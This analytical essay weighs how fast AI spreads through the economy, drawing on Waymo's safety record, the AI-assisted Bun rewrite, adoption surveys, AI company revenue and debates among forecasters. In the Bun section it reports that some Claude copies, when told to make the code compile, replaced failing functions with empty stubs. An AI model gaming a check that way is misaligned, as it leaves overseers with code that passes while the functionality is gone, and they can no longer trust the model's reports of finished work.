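By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles in five urban areas without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The calculation is the company's own, though its safety research has undergone peer review. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures don't show how safely they would drive on an unmapped country road in snow.

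Rare situations still cause trouble after 17 years. In May 2026, one car approached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic, recognised his signal to stop, and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once they had cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Almost any human driver would have remembered the officer, but the software did not keep his instruction in force while he was out of sight.

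Waymo has found it harder to keep its cars off closed roads. It recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reports, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, that eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November that year. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on the 9th. It added further restrictions over the next two days.

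None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. California still barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A regulator can therefore halt part of a service over one kind of error that its maker can't reliably prevent, even when the service is safer than human drivers on average. This may be sensible where road crews are working behind the cones.

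Software repairs can be distributed quickly, and Waymo had put a temporary fix for the closed-lane problem on all 4,488 vehicles by 11 November. But a fast update may not work. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations regulators were examining a year later happened after the company said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations over school buses since March 2026.

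Of the three cases, driverless cars best support the view that deployment will be slow. Cars could drive themselves down ordinary streets years before anyone would let them do so empty, and much of the time in between went to handling rare situations. Driving is also unusually hard to hand over to a machine, because a mistake can kill someone and the car can't go back and try again. Waymo took 13 years to reach driverless service in San Francisco but then increased its weekly rides tenfold in about two years, so a system that takes a long time to become reliable may still spread quickly afterwards.

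### Does AI have to learn on the road?

Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars to argue that safety limits how fast systems can improve through real-world use. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers use to improve the car again. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. For cars it took more than two decades, because engineers could not safely let an unproven car drive many more miles in each round than in the last. Narayanan told Cotra that engineers won't always have to program the rare cases by hand, since systems can learn them. But he thinks much of this learning has to happen inside organisations doing real work, where people may not want to serve as test subjects.

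The AI Futures Project reply that teenagers need only months of occasional practice to learn to drive, and that some can manage after 10 to 20 hours. Any limit the world sets on how fast driving can be learned must be high enough to allow this. They argue that driverless cars have taken so long to develop because of poor data efficiency, meaning that the systems learn little from each hour of experience. They expect data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills, and see no reason why it should stop at the human level.

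They are right that two decades is not a law of nature. The teenager is a slightly misleading comparison, though, because she already has about 16 years' practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. An AI system would need equivalent practice, which might come from video, games and simulated streets. Narayanan told Cotra that convincing simulations, or strong transfer of skills from games to open-ended tasks, would be evidence against his speed limit. Experiments could therefore test the prediction on which the two camps disagree.

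A self-driving system that needed less data to learn would still have to be shown to be safe. We let teenagers drive after a short test because we know roughly how earlier teenagers turned out, but a new system has no such record. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. American roads see roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a new system does better. Faster learning doesn't reduce that number, because the regulator needs those miles as evidence of safety however little driving the system needed for training.

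A fleet of Waymo's present size could cover 240 million miles in only about 14 months, since Waymo's total rose from a little over 220 million miles in March 2026 to 271 million in June. Engineers could judge a system's record on milder crashes sooner, because these are more common, and regulators might accept some simulated driving as evidence. On the other hand, a major software change could make some of the old evidence obsolete. Faster learning could probably shorten development from decades to a few years, but twenty hours of practice would not be enough to justify putting an unknown system on every street.

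### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using AI to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He wanted Rust because it rejects many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. He estimates that without AI the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that it would never have been done. Sumner is an interested party, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, employs him, and made the model he used, an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

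Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the change and not the reasons for it. The copies finished the rewriting in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the new code worked yet. Most of the remaining time went on fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then getting the code to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May 2026, once it passed all of them.

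The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner later counted 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. He also had to supervise the work closely. Early on, copies of Claude interfered with one another's unsaved work, and when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. He noticed these problems and changed the instructions.

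Narayanan told Cotra in 2025 that he'd seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. He said an agent that reliably managed tasks like shopping or planning a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was slow and expensive because it triple-checked everything. The Bun port comes close to this for software. Dozens of copies checked one another's work at considerable expense, and the result was good enough to use. The programmer Simon Willison independently confirmed part of this when he found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun (Willison, 2026).

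Bun was an unusually favourable case. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, the tests returned results within minutes or hours, and a failed attempt harmed nobody. Sumner could also approve the result without asking a regulator or a client. Even so, Anthropic did not release a version of Claude Code that used the new Bun until 17 June. That was 34 days after he merged it, three times as long as writing and testing the code had taken.

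The port is strong evidence that AI can do a year of engineering in days when it can easily check its own work. Some of the billing office's engineering can be checked this easily, including the connections between its record systems. It is less clear whether an AI could also do the rest of the work of fitting a system to the office. Nobody can tell whether an appeal was any good until the insurer answers, and 64 copies of Claude would have to wait as long for that answer as one clerk does.

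## How fast is AI being adopted now, and what does that show?

Most surveys count a hospital as an AI user whether one billing clerk asked a chatbot to tidy a letter last week or the hospital rebuilt its whole appeals process around a model. Adoption figures are therefore hard to interpret. In the newest surveys, the share of firms using AI ranges from a quarter to nearly nine tenths, and most of the firms surveyed have seen little effect on profits or jobs.

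### A quarter of American firms

The US Census Bureau has the most consistent figures. Every two weeks it sends a questionnaire to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so each one receives it every twelve weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tabulates the results, reports that 17.3% of businesses with employees said yes in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a consistent range of 17% to 20% for December to May.

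Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that older figures are not comparable with newer ones because the Bureau broadened its question. It used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of the largest firms said yes. By February 2026, about 30% said yes to the broader question. Much of that apparent increase in adoption came from the change in wording.

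The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this. The share saying yes dipped to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0% in the survey ending on 1 November.

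These percentages count a five-person plumbing firm and a hospital chain equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI, but that these firms employed 32% of workers, based on extra questions the Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. This difference is partly because large firms have more departments, and a firm counts as a user if only one of them uses AI. Among the adopters, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

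Health care is slightly ahead of the rest of the economy. In early October, 27.6% of businesses in the category, which also includes child care, used AI. Nursing homes and other residential facilities used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

Firms have also become better at predicting their own adoption. TechInformed (2026) describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations with what they did six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. This shows only modest foresight, since some firms may have already signed contracts for AI when they made their predictions.

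### A curve through two points

The logistic curve used earlier for electric motors can be used to estimate the speed of adoption from two such figures. On that curve, the odds of adoption, s/(1 − s), grow by a constant percentage each year, and k is the rate. If the share s was 18% in November 2025 and 22% eight months later, which roughly matches the Census results, the odds rose from 0.220 to 0.282, a factor of 1.28. The natural logarithm of 1.28 is about 0.25, and dividing that by two thirds of a year gives a k of about 0.38. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k years, or about 12 years. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by the end of 2029, and 90% in 2035.

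This is an illustration, not a forecast, because small changes in the inputs change the answer a lot. The published figures, 17.3% and 21.8%, give 10.6 years instead of 12. Replacing the July figure with October's gives 8.7 years. The survey results also fluctuate: in early 2026 the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks. A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can pass exactly through any two rising points below that ceiling, so the fit is no evidence that adoption will follow the curve.

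The calculation assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only half ever do, the published figures imply that adoption will rise from 10% to 90% of its final level in 8 years, then level off at half of all firms. Near-universal adoption seems plausible only if AI comes built into ordinary office programs, in which case some firms may use it without knowing.

The comparison with electricity also makes AI adoption look faster than it is. Twelve years is about a third of the 37 that the same curve gave for factory motors, but the motor figures measured the share of power capacity, while the Census figures count any use. The Census method would have counted a mill with one electric motor among its steam-driven looms the same as a fully electrified one.

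### Wider use than effect

Surveys of other groups find much higher adoption. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme for small businesses. *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), compiled by the software vendor Fullstory, gives the latest results from the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey of organisations.

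| Survey | Share using AI | How deep the use goes |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 24.6% of firms in October 2026 | 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer functions the winter before |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms | Executives use it for 1.5 hours a week on average |
| Goldman Sachs alumni | 86% of small businesses | 15% have fully integrated it into core operations |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% of respondents | 37% report a positive effect on profit |

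The levels differ largely because of who answered. Owners who signed up for a Goldman Sachs business course are probably keener on new tools than the average owner. The second column is more consistent, and shows that far fewer firms have reorganised around AI, or profited from it, than have tried it.

McKinsey's respondents report fast growth in AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents up, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on profit was 37%, about the same as the year before. Profit is an imperfect test, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers and because the gains might come late, as the J-curve suggests.

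Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives is harder to explain away. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three, which would be useful but not transformative.

### A billion users, and how many hours?

ChatGPT has spread faster among individuals than AI has among firms. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's announced weekly user counts: 100 million in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. Growth seemed to slow between February and August 2026, when ChatGPT added about 100 million users, but OpenAI then claimed another 200 million in about two months. These are the company's own figures, and someone who asks one question a week counts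 as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI had reported a little under 60 million, counting consumers and businesses together. Paying users have grown by about 70% in ten months, while weekly users have grown by about a third, which suggests that people are finding more in ChatGPT worth paying for.

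The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. But most people used AI infrequently, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The corresponding gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to saving 15 minutes for every hour of use.

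Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with computers ignores how intensively people used each technology, and that a computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. The objection about intensity is a good one. The difference in cost explains why AI spread faster, but it doesn't show that AI spread more slowly than the figures suggest. A general AI that people could use on devices they already own would have the same cost advantage.

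The estimate of hours is more than two years old, and more people have started using AI at work since then. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Hours are also becoming a worse measure of adoption. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that watch a user's email and calendar and browse websites without waiting for a prompt. A dot could work all afternoon for somebody who spent two minutes instructing it, and a survey of working hours would record only the two minutes. People still don't trust these agents with everything, though, and users have to confirm every payment a dot makes through OpenAI's payment service.

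### What customers spend

Revenue, unlike a count of users, reflects how much customers value what they use. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), citing the company's filing with the US financial regulator, reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from over 140% to 47%, which is still extremely fast for a company of that size.

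OpenAI's revenue is less certain, because the company is not public and much of the information comes from unnamed people. One of them put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since given the same figure. But in September, Mills reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That measure usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which would put September at about $5.8 billion and leave only $4.2 billion for July and August combined. For both reports to be right, monthly revenue would have had to stay flat through the summer and then nearly triple in September. The reports may instead count different things, such as contracts that customers have signed but not yet paid for. The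 quarterly figure is safer to use.

Together the two companies now take in about $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year. The sum is approximate because they have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times.

Much of this growth comes from existing customers. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which measures how those customers' spending has changed. If the figure covers a year, as is usual, they now spend about nine times as much. Over roughly the same year, the share of American firms using AI rose by less than half. So some customers are increasing their use of AI much faster than the share of firms using it is growing, and adoption surveys cannot show this.

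However, Anthropic's customers are not representative of the whole economy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly to its popular programming tool. Software is also where a model can most easily test its own work, as the rewriting of Bun showed.

### More code, but how much more software?

In a study of AI's effect on software work, He and colleagues found that 802 developers opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as at baseline. A pull request is a set of changes proposed for a shared program. Somebody normally has to review the changes before they go in, so twice as many proposals need not mean twice as many improvements.

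Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases, the finished versions that reach users, by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that downloads did not rise to match.

If activity is 2.8 times its old level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, each release has more than twice as much coding behind it. Releases may have become bigger or better, or developers may be discarding more code now that writing it takes less effort, or spending longer deciding what to ship. Either of the last two explanations would fit Fullstory's finding that 80% of people who work on companies' websites and apps now spend more time reviewing AI's output. The 180% increase in activity is also the top of a range, so the gap will be smaller for many developers.

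A 30% rise in releases is large compared with the gains executives report for their firms as a whole. But it comes from a field with unusually capable AI tools and few legal obstacles, so a billing office, for example, would probably gain less from the same models.

### Do the boldest users set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor think figures like these support their view that releasing AI is different from its diffusion, because most people who have AI use it only lightly. They have also complained that people disagree about how fast AI is spreading now, as well as how fast it will spread, and they say the field should put more effort into measuring diffusion.

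The AI Futures Project thinks they are looking at the wrong users. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These people did not wait for their hospital or firm to buy AI tools. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it, which also supports the view that much use is informal.

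The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed retailing. The group suggests that an official could have used a chatbot to work out American tariff rates in 2025 in a single session, although the government denied this. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in an archive that still uses paper, makes little difference.

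I think this argument succeeds against any claim that AI has spread slowly among individuals.

It is weaker on what people can do alone. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan, and a clerk can ask it to draft an appeal, but neither can change the insurer's forms or decide who is liable for a false statement. People can start using AI without their institution, but this does little to bring about the later stage of adoption, in which organisations change. The 76% figure also measures only whether doctors had used ChatGPT, not how many of their decisions it affected.

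The boldest users can set the pace for everyone else only if cautious users lose something by waiting. A software company that ships late can lose customers within months. A hospital with a slow billing office will lose money, but few patients choose a hospital by how it files billing appeals. The group's argument is therefore stronger for competitive industries than for medicine, the source of its best-known example.

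The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that all its figures for AI use were the lowest they would ever be, and that people's willingness to pay was growing historically fast. Revenue since then has confirmed this. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of decades of gradual change will take much longer to test, but nothing in the data for 2026 contradicts it.

### Is slow diffusion an excuse for weak models?

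In December 2025, Patel dismissed talk of slow diffusion and took AI's low earnings outside programming as a sign that the models could not yet do the jobs. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total. He reasoned that companies would gladly spend trillions on AI if its work were equally good, just as they already hire people all the time without decades of preparation.

Patel illustrated what was missing with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will find it worthwhile to build a training programme for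 every such task in every workplace. A human assistant would learn the task after a few corrections.

Patel put the shortfall in revenue at "4 orders of magnitude", or a factor of 10,000. This was too high even then, because $30 trillion divided by 10,000 is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone earned more than that in 2025. The reported growth rates imply that OpenAI took in about $3.4 billion and Anthropic about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a combined annual rate of about $19 billion. The table compares that rate with two possible targets, since Patel mentions both trillions in spending and tens of trillions in wages.

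| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of both companies, as an annual rate | About $19 billion | About $108 billion |
| Growth needed to reach $2 trillion | 105 times | 19 times |
| Growth needed to reach $30 trillion | 1,600 times | 280 times |

So the shortfall was two or three orders of magnitude when he wrote, and is now between one and two and a half orders. Counting Google and other sellers would shrink it further. His argument still holds, because a factor of 19 still needs explaining. But he also guessed that models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on learning from experience. The two companies' revenue grew more than fivefold in the last year. If it only doubles over the next year, it will pass $200 billion in autumn 2027. Either the models are improving faster than he expected, or they can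 earn that much with less ability to learn from experience than he thought they needed.

Low revenue is not a reliable sign of low ability either, because prices depend on competition as well as on what the work is worth. The AI work on the Bun port, for example, would probably have cost much less than a year's pay for the engineers it replaced. If several companies sold human-level workers, they would undercut one another, and their revenue could be far below the wages of the people they replaced. OpenAI has already cut prices aggressively. Revenue also depends on supply, since no laboratory could sell trillions of dollars' worth of work without the computers to run it on. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing capacity.

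Part of Patel's evidence that the models are not good enough is that nobody is paying trillions for them. That inference works only if a good enough model would spread quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Revenue alone can't settle the matter, because it would be low for now whether the models are not good enough or adoption is slow.

### Separating friction from missing ability

When a tool becomes easier to use but its abilities stay roughly the same, the change in use helps show what was limiting adoption. Few people chose ChatGPT's "thinking" models for themselves, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of slower answers rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing between quick and slow answers automatically. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 was also a new model, but the need to choose from a menu, rather than the limits of the technology, had evidently held most of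 those users back.

The opposite approach is to look where adoption faces the least friction. Anthropic can use Claude at cost and doesn't need convincing that AI is useful, and it says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Yet its headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to about 5,300. Revenue grew much faster, so revenue per employee rose sharply. Still, if Anthropic could have run copies of Claude that fully replaced its staff, it would have had little reason to hire more than 3,000 people. This is good evidence that the models still lacked important abilities in 2026, and that Patel was at least partly right.

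The timing of increases in AI use could also help show whether adoption is limited by the models or by friction within firms. If a firm's use jumps within weeks of a new model's release, with nothing else changed, the old model was probably not good enough. If use climbs steadily on the same model, people are probably still learning and reorganising. The Census figures rose by about a third of a percentage point per survey, without an obvious jump. This is only slight evidence for friction, because the figures count firms that use AI and so miss increased use by firms that had already adopted it. Records of how much each firm uses AI, and for what, would be much more informative, and the laboratories already have some of them.

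In McKinsey's survey, adoption of agents is stuck at 22% among small organisations while large ones pull ahead. One would expect the opposite if committees and old habits were the main obstacle. A likely reason is that fitting an agent to a business takes skilled engineers, and a large firm can spread their cost over more work. One could call this need for engineers friction, but one could equally call it a gap in the agents' ability, since a capable new employee doesn't need a team of engineers to start work.

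A fairer test would compare the machine with a person in the same position. Suppose the billing office gave an AI agent and a competent temporary clerk the same logins, the same briefing and three months of appeals. If both spend weeks waiting for the insurer, the agent's abilities are not causing the delay. If the agent repeats a mistake after a supervisor corrects it and the clerk does not, the agent lacks an ability that the job requires. If the agent's letters are as good as the clerk's but only the clerk may send them, the obstacle is the hospital's rules or its lawyers, and a better model will not remove it unless the improvement convinces the hospital or its lawyers to let the agent send letters.

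## Could a general AI overcome the obstacles to its own use?

Even if the AI agent passed that test and learned the billing office's work as easily as the temporary clerk, the hospital would still need someone to connect the agent to the record systems, retrain the staff, satisfy the lawyers and negotiate with the insurer. People had to do this kind of work for every earlier technology. But most of it is cognitive, so a general AI could do much of it too.

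The AI researcher David Scott Krueger built an argument for very fast deployment on this idea in *The real AI deploys itself*, a post of 25 September 2025. By "real AI" he means a system at least as good as top human scientists at learning from experiments, which is a higher bar than general AI. He lists four kinds of friction that people expect to slow AI down: it may need real-world experience, firms have to fit it into their work, managers are reluctant to trust it, and regulation may hold it back. He accepts that all four matter for today's AI. His reasons for thinking they would not hold back real AI run roughly as follows:

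1. Expert labour can already remove much of this friction.
2. The friction persists because expert labour is scarce.
3. Real AI would make expert labour plentiful, by supplying teams of scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists.
4. Companies would use it for this, because adopting real AI would give them a large advantage over their competitors.

Krueger concludes that deployment could be "lightning-quick", even if the AI never escapes from its makers. A company could offer every hospital free AI consultants to plan the change and a free one-month trial of an AI workforce.

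### Is it like hiring someone?

Krueger's argument is slightly circular, because a hospital has to start using an AI consultant before it can benefit from one, and that is already a form of adoption. The argument therefore depends on this first step being easy.

Patel thinks a firm would find it easier to take on a humanlike AI than to hire a person. The AI could read the firm's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and pick up whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Patel also compares hiring to what economists call a "lemons market", where buyers struggle to tell good from bad, as they do with used cars. An employer who has vetted one copy of a model can start another without the risk of a bad hire.

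This advantage has limits. The hospital would have vetted the copy only for the work it had already done, and would have to vet it again when the supplier retrained the model. Any fault the vetting missed would be in every copy, a risk that worries malpractice insurers about radiology software. The hospital also would not let the AI read every patient's file on its first day, however fast it could read, just as it would not let a new clerk do so.

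Patel borrows another comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks people who expect slow adoption how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately. Byrnes says that however they do it, AGI will be able to do the same. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, he blames economics teaching for some of the disagreement. He thinks many economists have separate intuitions about labour and capital, and that neither set fits a machine that can look for its own work.

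A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, an essay about steam engines and electric motors, argues that how fast people expect general AI to spread depends on what they compare it to. Those who think of it as a new technology will expect it to take decades, while those who think of it as an educated, enterprising immigrant will expect years, months or even weeks, because such an immigrant finds opportunities and adapts to them. The commenter adds that no existing AI could do this, and that it would probably take a new kind of learning algorithm.

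Another reader doubted that the median immigrant integrates so quickly. Someone with a strong reputation at home might soon run an important desk at an investment bank, but most immigrants start with odd jobs. The objection applies less to a general AI, which would start with the skills of many professions, though without a reputation.

The law is a bigger problem for the comparison between general AI and skilled immigrants, because skill alone doesn't get an immigrant past the border. Economic Innovation Group's *Exceptional by Design* (2025), a report on skilled immigration to the United States, says that even simple paperwork can take years and that current visas make starting a business prohibitively difficult. The immigrants who seem to integrate immediately have already been through this process.

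Once admitted, an immigrant enters a system built for people. She has a legal name, can open a bank account, can sign a contract, and can lose her licence or go to prison if she commits fraud. Employers take all this for granted. An AI system has no legal standing of its own, so someone else has to sign contracts for it and answer for its mistakes.

This rules out an AI that arrives alone and looks for a job. It is a much weaker objection to AI labour supplied by a company, because the company can sign the contract and accept the liability, as the maker of the eye test IDx-DR did. The company may therefore be better compared to a contractor who sends in staff. Hospitals bring in contractors quickly for work that someone else has already defined, and more slowly when the contract raises new questions about who is to blame.

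### What more labour can and can't remove

Another commenter on the essay about slow transitions describes integration as a fixed number of engineer-hours, adjusted for competence. If AI supplies those hours, the work finishes sooner. Suppose the billing service needs 6,000 hours of skilled work. A team of five doing 200 hours a week would take 30 weeks. If the hospital also spends 20 weeks waiting for the insurer's replies and for legal approval, and nothing overlaps, the project takes 50 weeks. Ten times as much labour cuts the project to 23 weeks, but a thousand times as much cuts it only to just over 20.

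So Krueger's conclusion depends on how much of the waiting is also a shortage of labour. The obstacles differ a good deal in this respect:

| Obstacle | What plentiful expert labour could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, training, documentation | Nearly all of it | Permission to enter the systems |
| Trust | Run tests, answer objections | A record of results |
| Regulation | Prepare evidence, lobby | Officials' decisions and opponents' lobbying |
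| Private data | Draft agreements, remove names | The owner's consent |
| Trial results | Design better and fewer trials | The time an outcome takes to appear |
| Legal authority | Propose a new rule | A lawmaker's vote or a licensed person's signature |
| Computing power | Write more efficient software | Building chips, data centres and power supplies |

Krueger's argument is most convincing on integration. A general AI could watch the clerks for a week, ask why they treat newborns' appeals differently, and write the manual that the hospital never wrote. It could train each clerk separately, and again after the next update. AI has already done the programming part of such a job quickly, in the rewriting of Bun. The hospital would still have to decide what the system may read and change, but integration might take a few meetings instead of a year of engineering.

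Existing organisations might not have to reorganise, because new ones could take over their work. The commenter who runs the website Gwern.net compares this substitution to a gold-rush town, which settlers could put up almost overnight without waiting for the local society to change. A new billing company, run mostly by a general AI, could likewise take over a hospital's appeals without retraining its clerks. The commenter had personally planned to commission ornate initial letters from human artists, which looked likely to cost thousands of dollars and take months of correspondence. When image generators became good enough, the commenter dropped the plan that night and used them instead. In that case, one person could make the decision, judge each picture at a glance and throw away the bad ones. The new billing company would still have to deal with an insurer that had not agreed to the change.

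AI labour helps less with gaining trust. Krueger expects real AI to be an excellent salesperson, able to understand and address a manager's hesitations, while competition puts pressure on those who still refuse. But if an AI could make a convincing case for an unreliable product, a sensible manager would learn little from its pitch. She would want to see other hospitals' results or a financial guarantee. A general AI could test itself on last year's appeals overnight, but getting a year's experience with live appeals would still take a year.

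Many people will evidently use an AI for casual questions even when they have little reason to trust it. The AI Futures Project cites an episode in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update. The company briefly took it down, and when it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Low trust might still stop a hospital from letting an AI system send letters in its name.

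On regulation, Krueger points to Uber, which broke laws to expand as fast as possible and by then had too many loyal customers for politicians to oppose it comfortably. He thinks AI companies could do the same. But Uber's drivers and passengers could complete a trip without the city's help, whereas a hospital can't win an appeal that the insurer refuses to open. AI companies would also face opponents with AI lobbyists. Narayanan made a similar point about business to Cotra: a company succeeds by having an edge over others, and a system that everyone can use gives nobody an edge. Krueger concedes that labour can add friction as well as remove it, but he expects the companies to stay ahead because they get to use their technology first. That advantage would be much smaller if rivals caught up within months than if one company had a long lead.

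A general AI could also shorten waits caused by a shortage of labour, but not all waits have that cause. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. As Krueger says, good scientists think hard about which experiments are worth running, so a general AI might need fewer trials, but it could not shorten that one. The insurer, by contrast, takes weeks to answer appeals mainly because they sit in a queue until someone can read them. An insurer with its own general AI could answer in minutes, though it might not want to, since it keeps its money until it answers.

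Legal authority hardly depends on labour. A general AI could draft a better rule on who may sign a radiology report and compile extensive evidence for it, but the legislature could still reject the rule. Hospitals could meet the existing rule by employing one physician to sign the system's reports. She would then limit how quickly the hospital could issue them, unless she signed some without reading them, in which case her signature would no longer be much of a check.

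A shortage of computing power could hold back even a system that everyone had approved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a later essay in which Patel argues that computing could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years, and that low-value uses such as generating short videos would be priced out. Suppose an AI clerk costs $5 an hour to run and a human clerk costs $35. If computing becomes ten times as expensive, the AI clerk costs $50, and the hospital keeps its human clerks because other buyers will pay more for the computing. Patel expects the shortage to end when robots do much of the work of making computing equipment.

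In the discussion under his economics post, Byrnes replies to a reader who raised the same worry. He argues that if a component runs short, people or AGIs will redesign the product to avoid it. He adds that human-level thought can run on sugar, water and oxygen, as it does in brains, and that there is plenty of open land for solar panels. The reader answers that changing to a different kind of computation probably involves many sequential steps. Brains are evidence that cheap general intelligence is physically possible, but not of how long it would take to build the factories.

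### A few decisive users

Convincing every hospital to use general AI is unnecessary if a few users, such as governments and armed forces, matter most. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which the group's own scenario had placed in late 2026.

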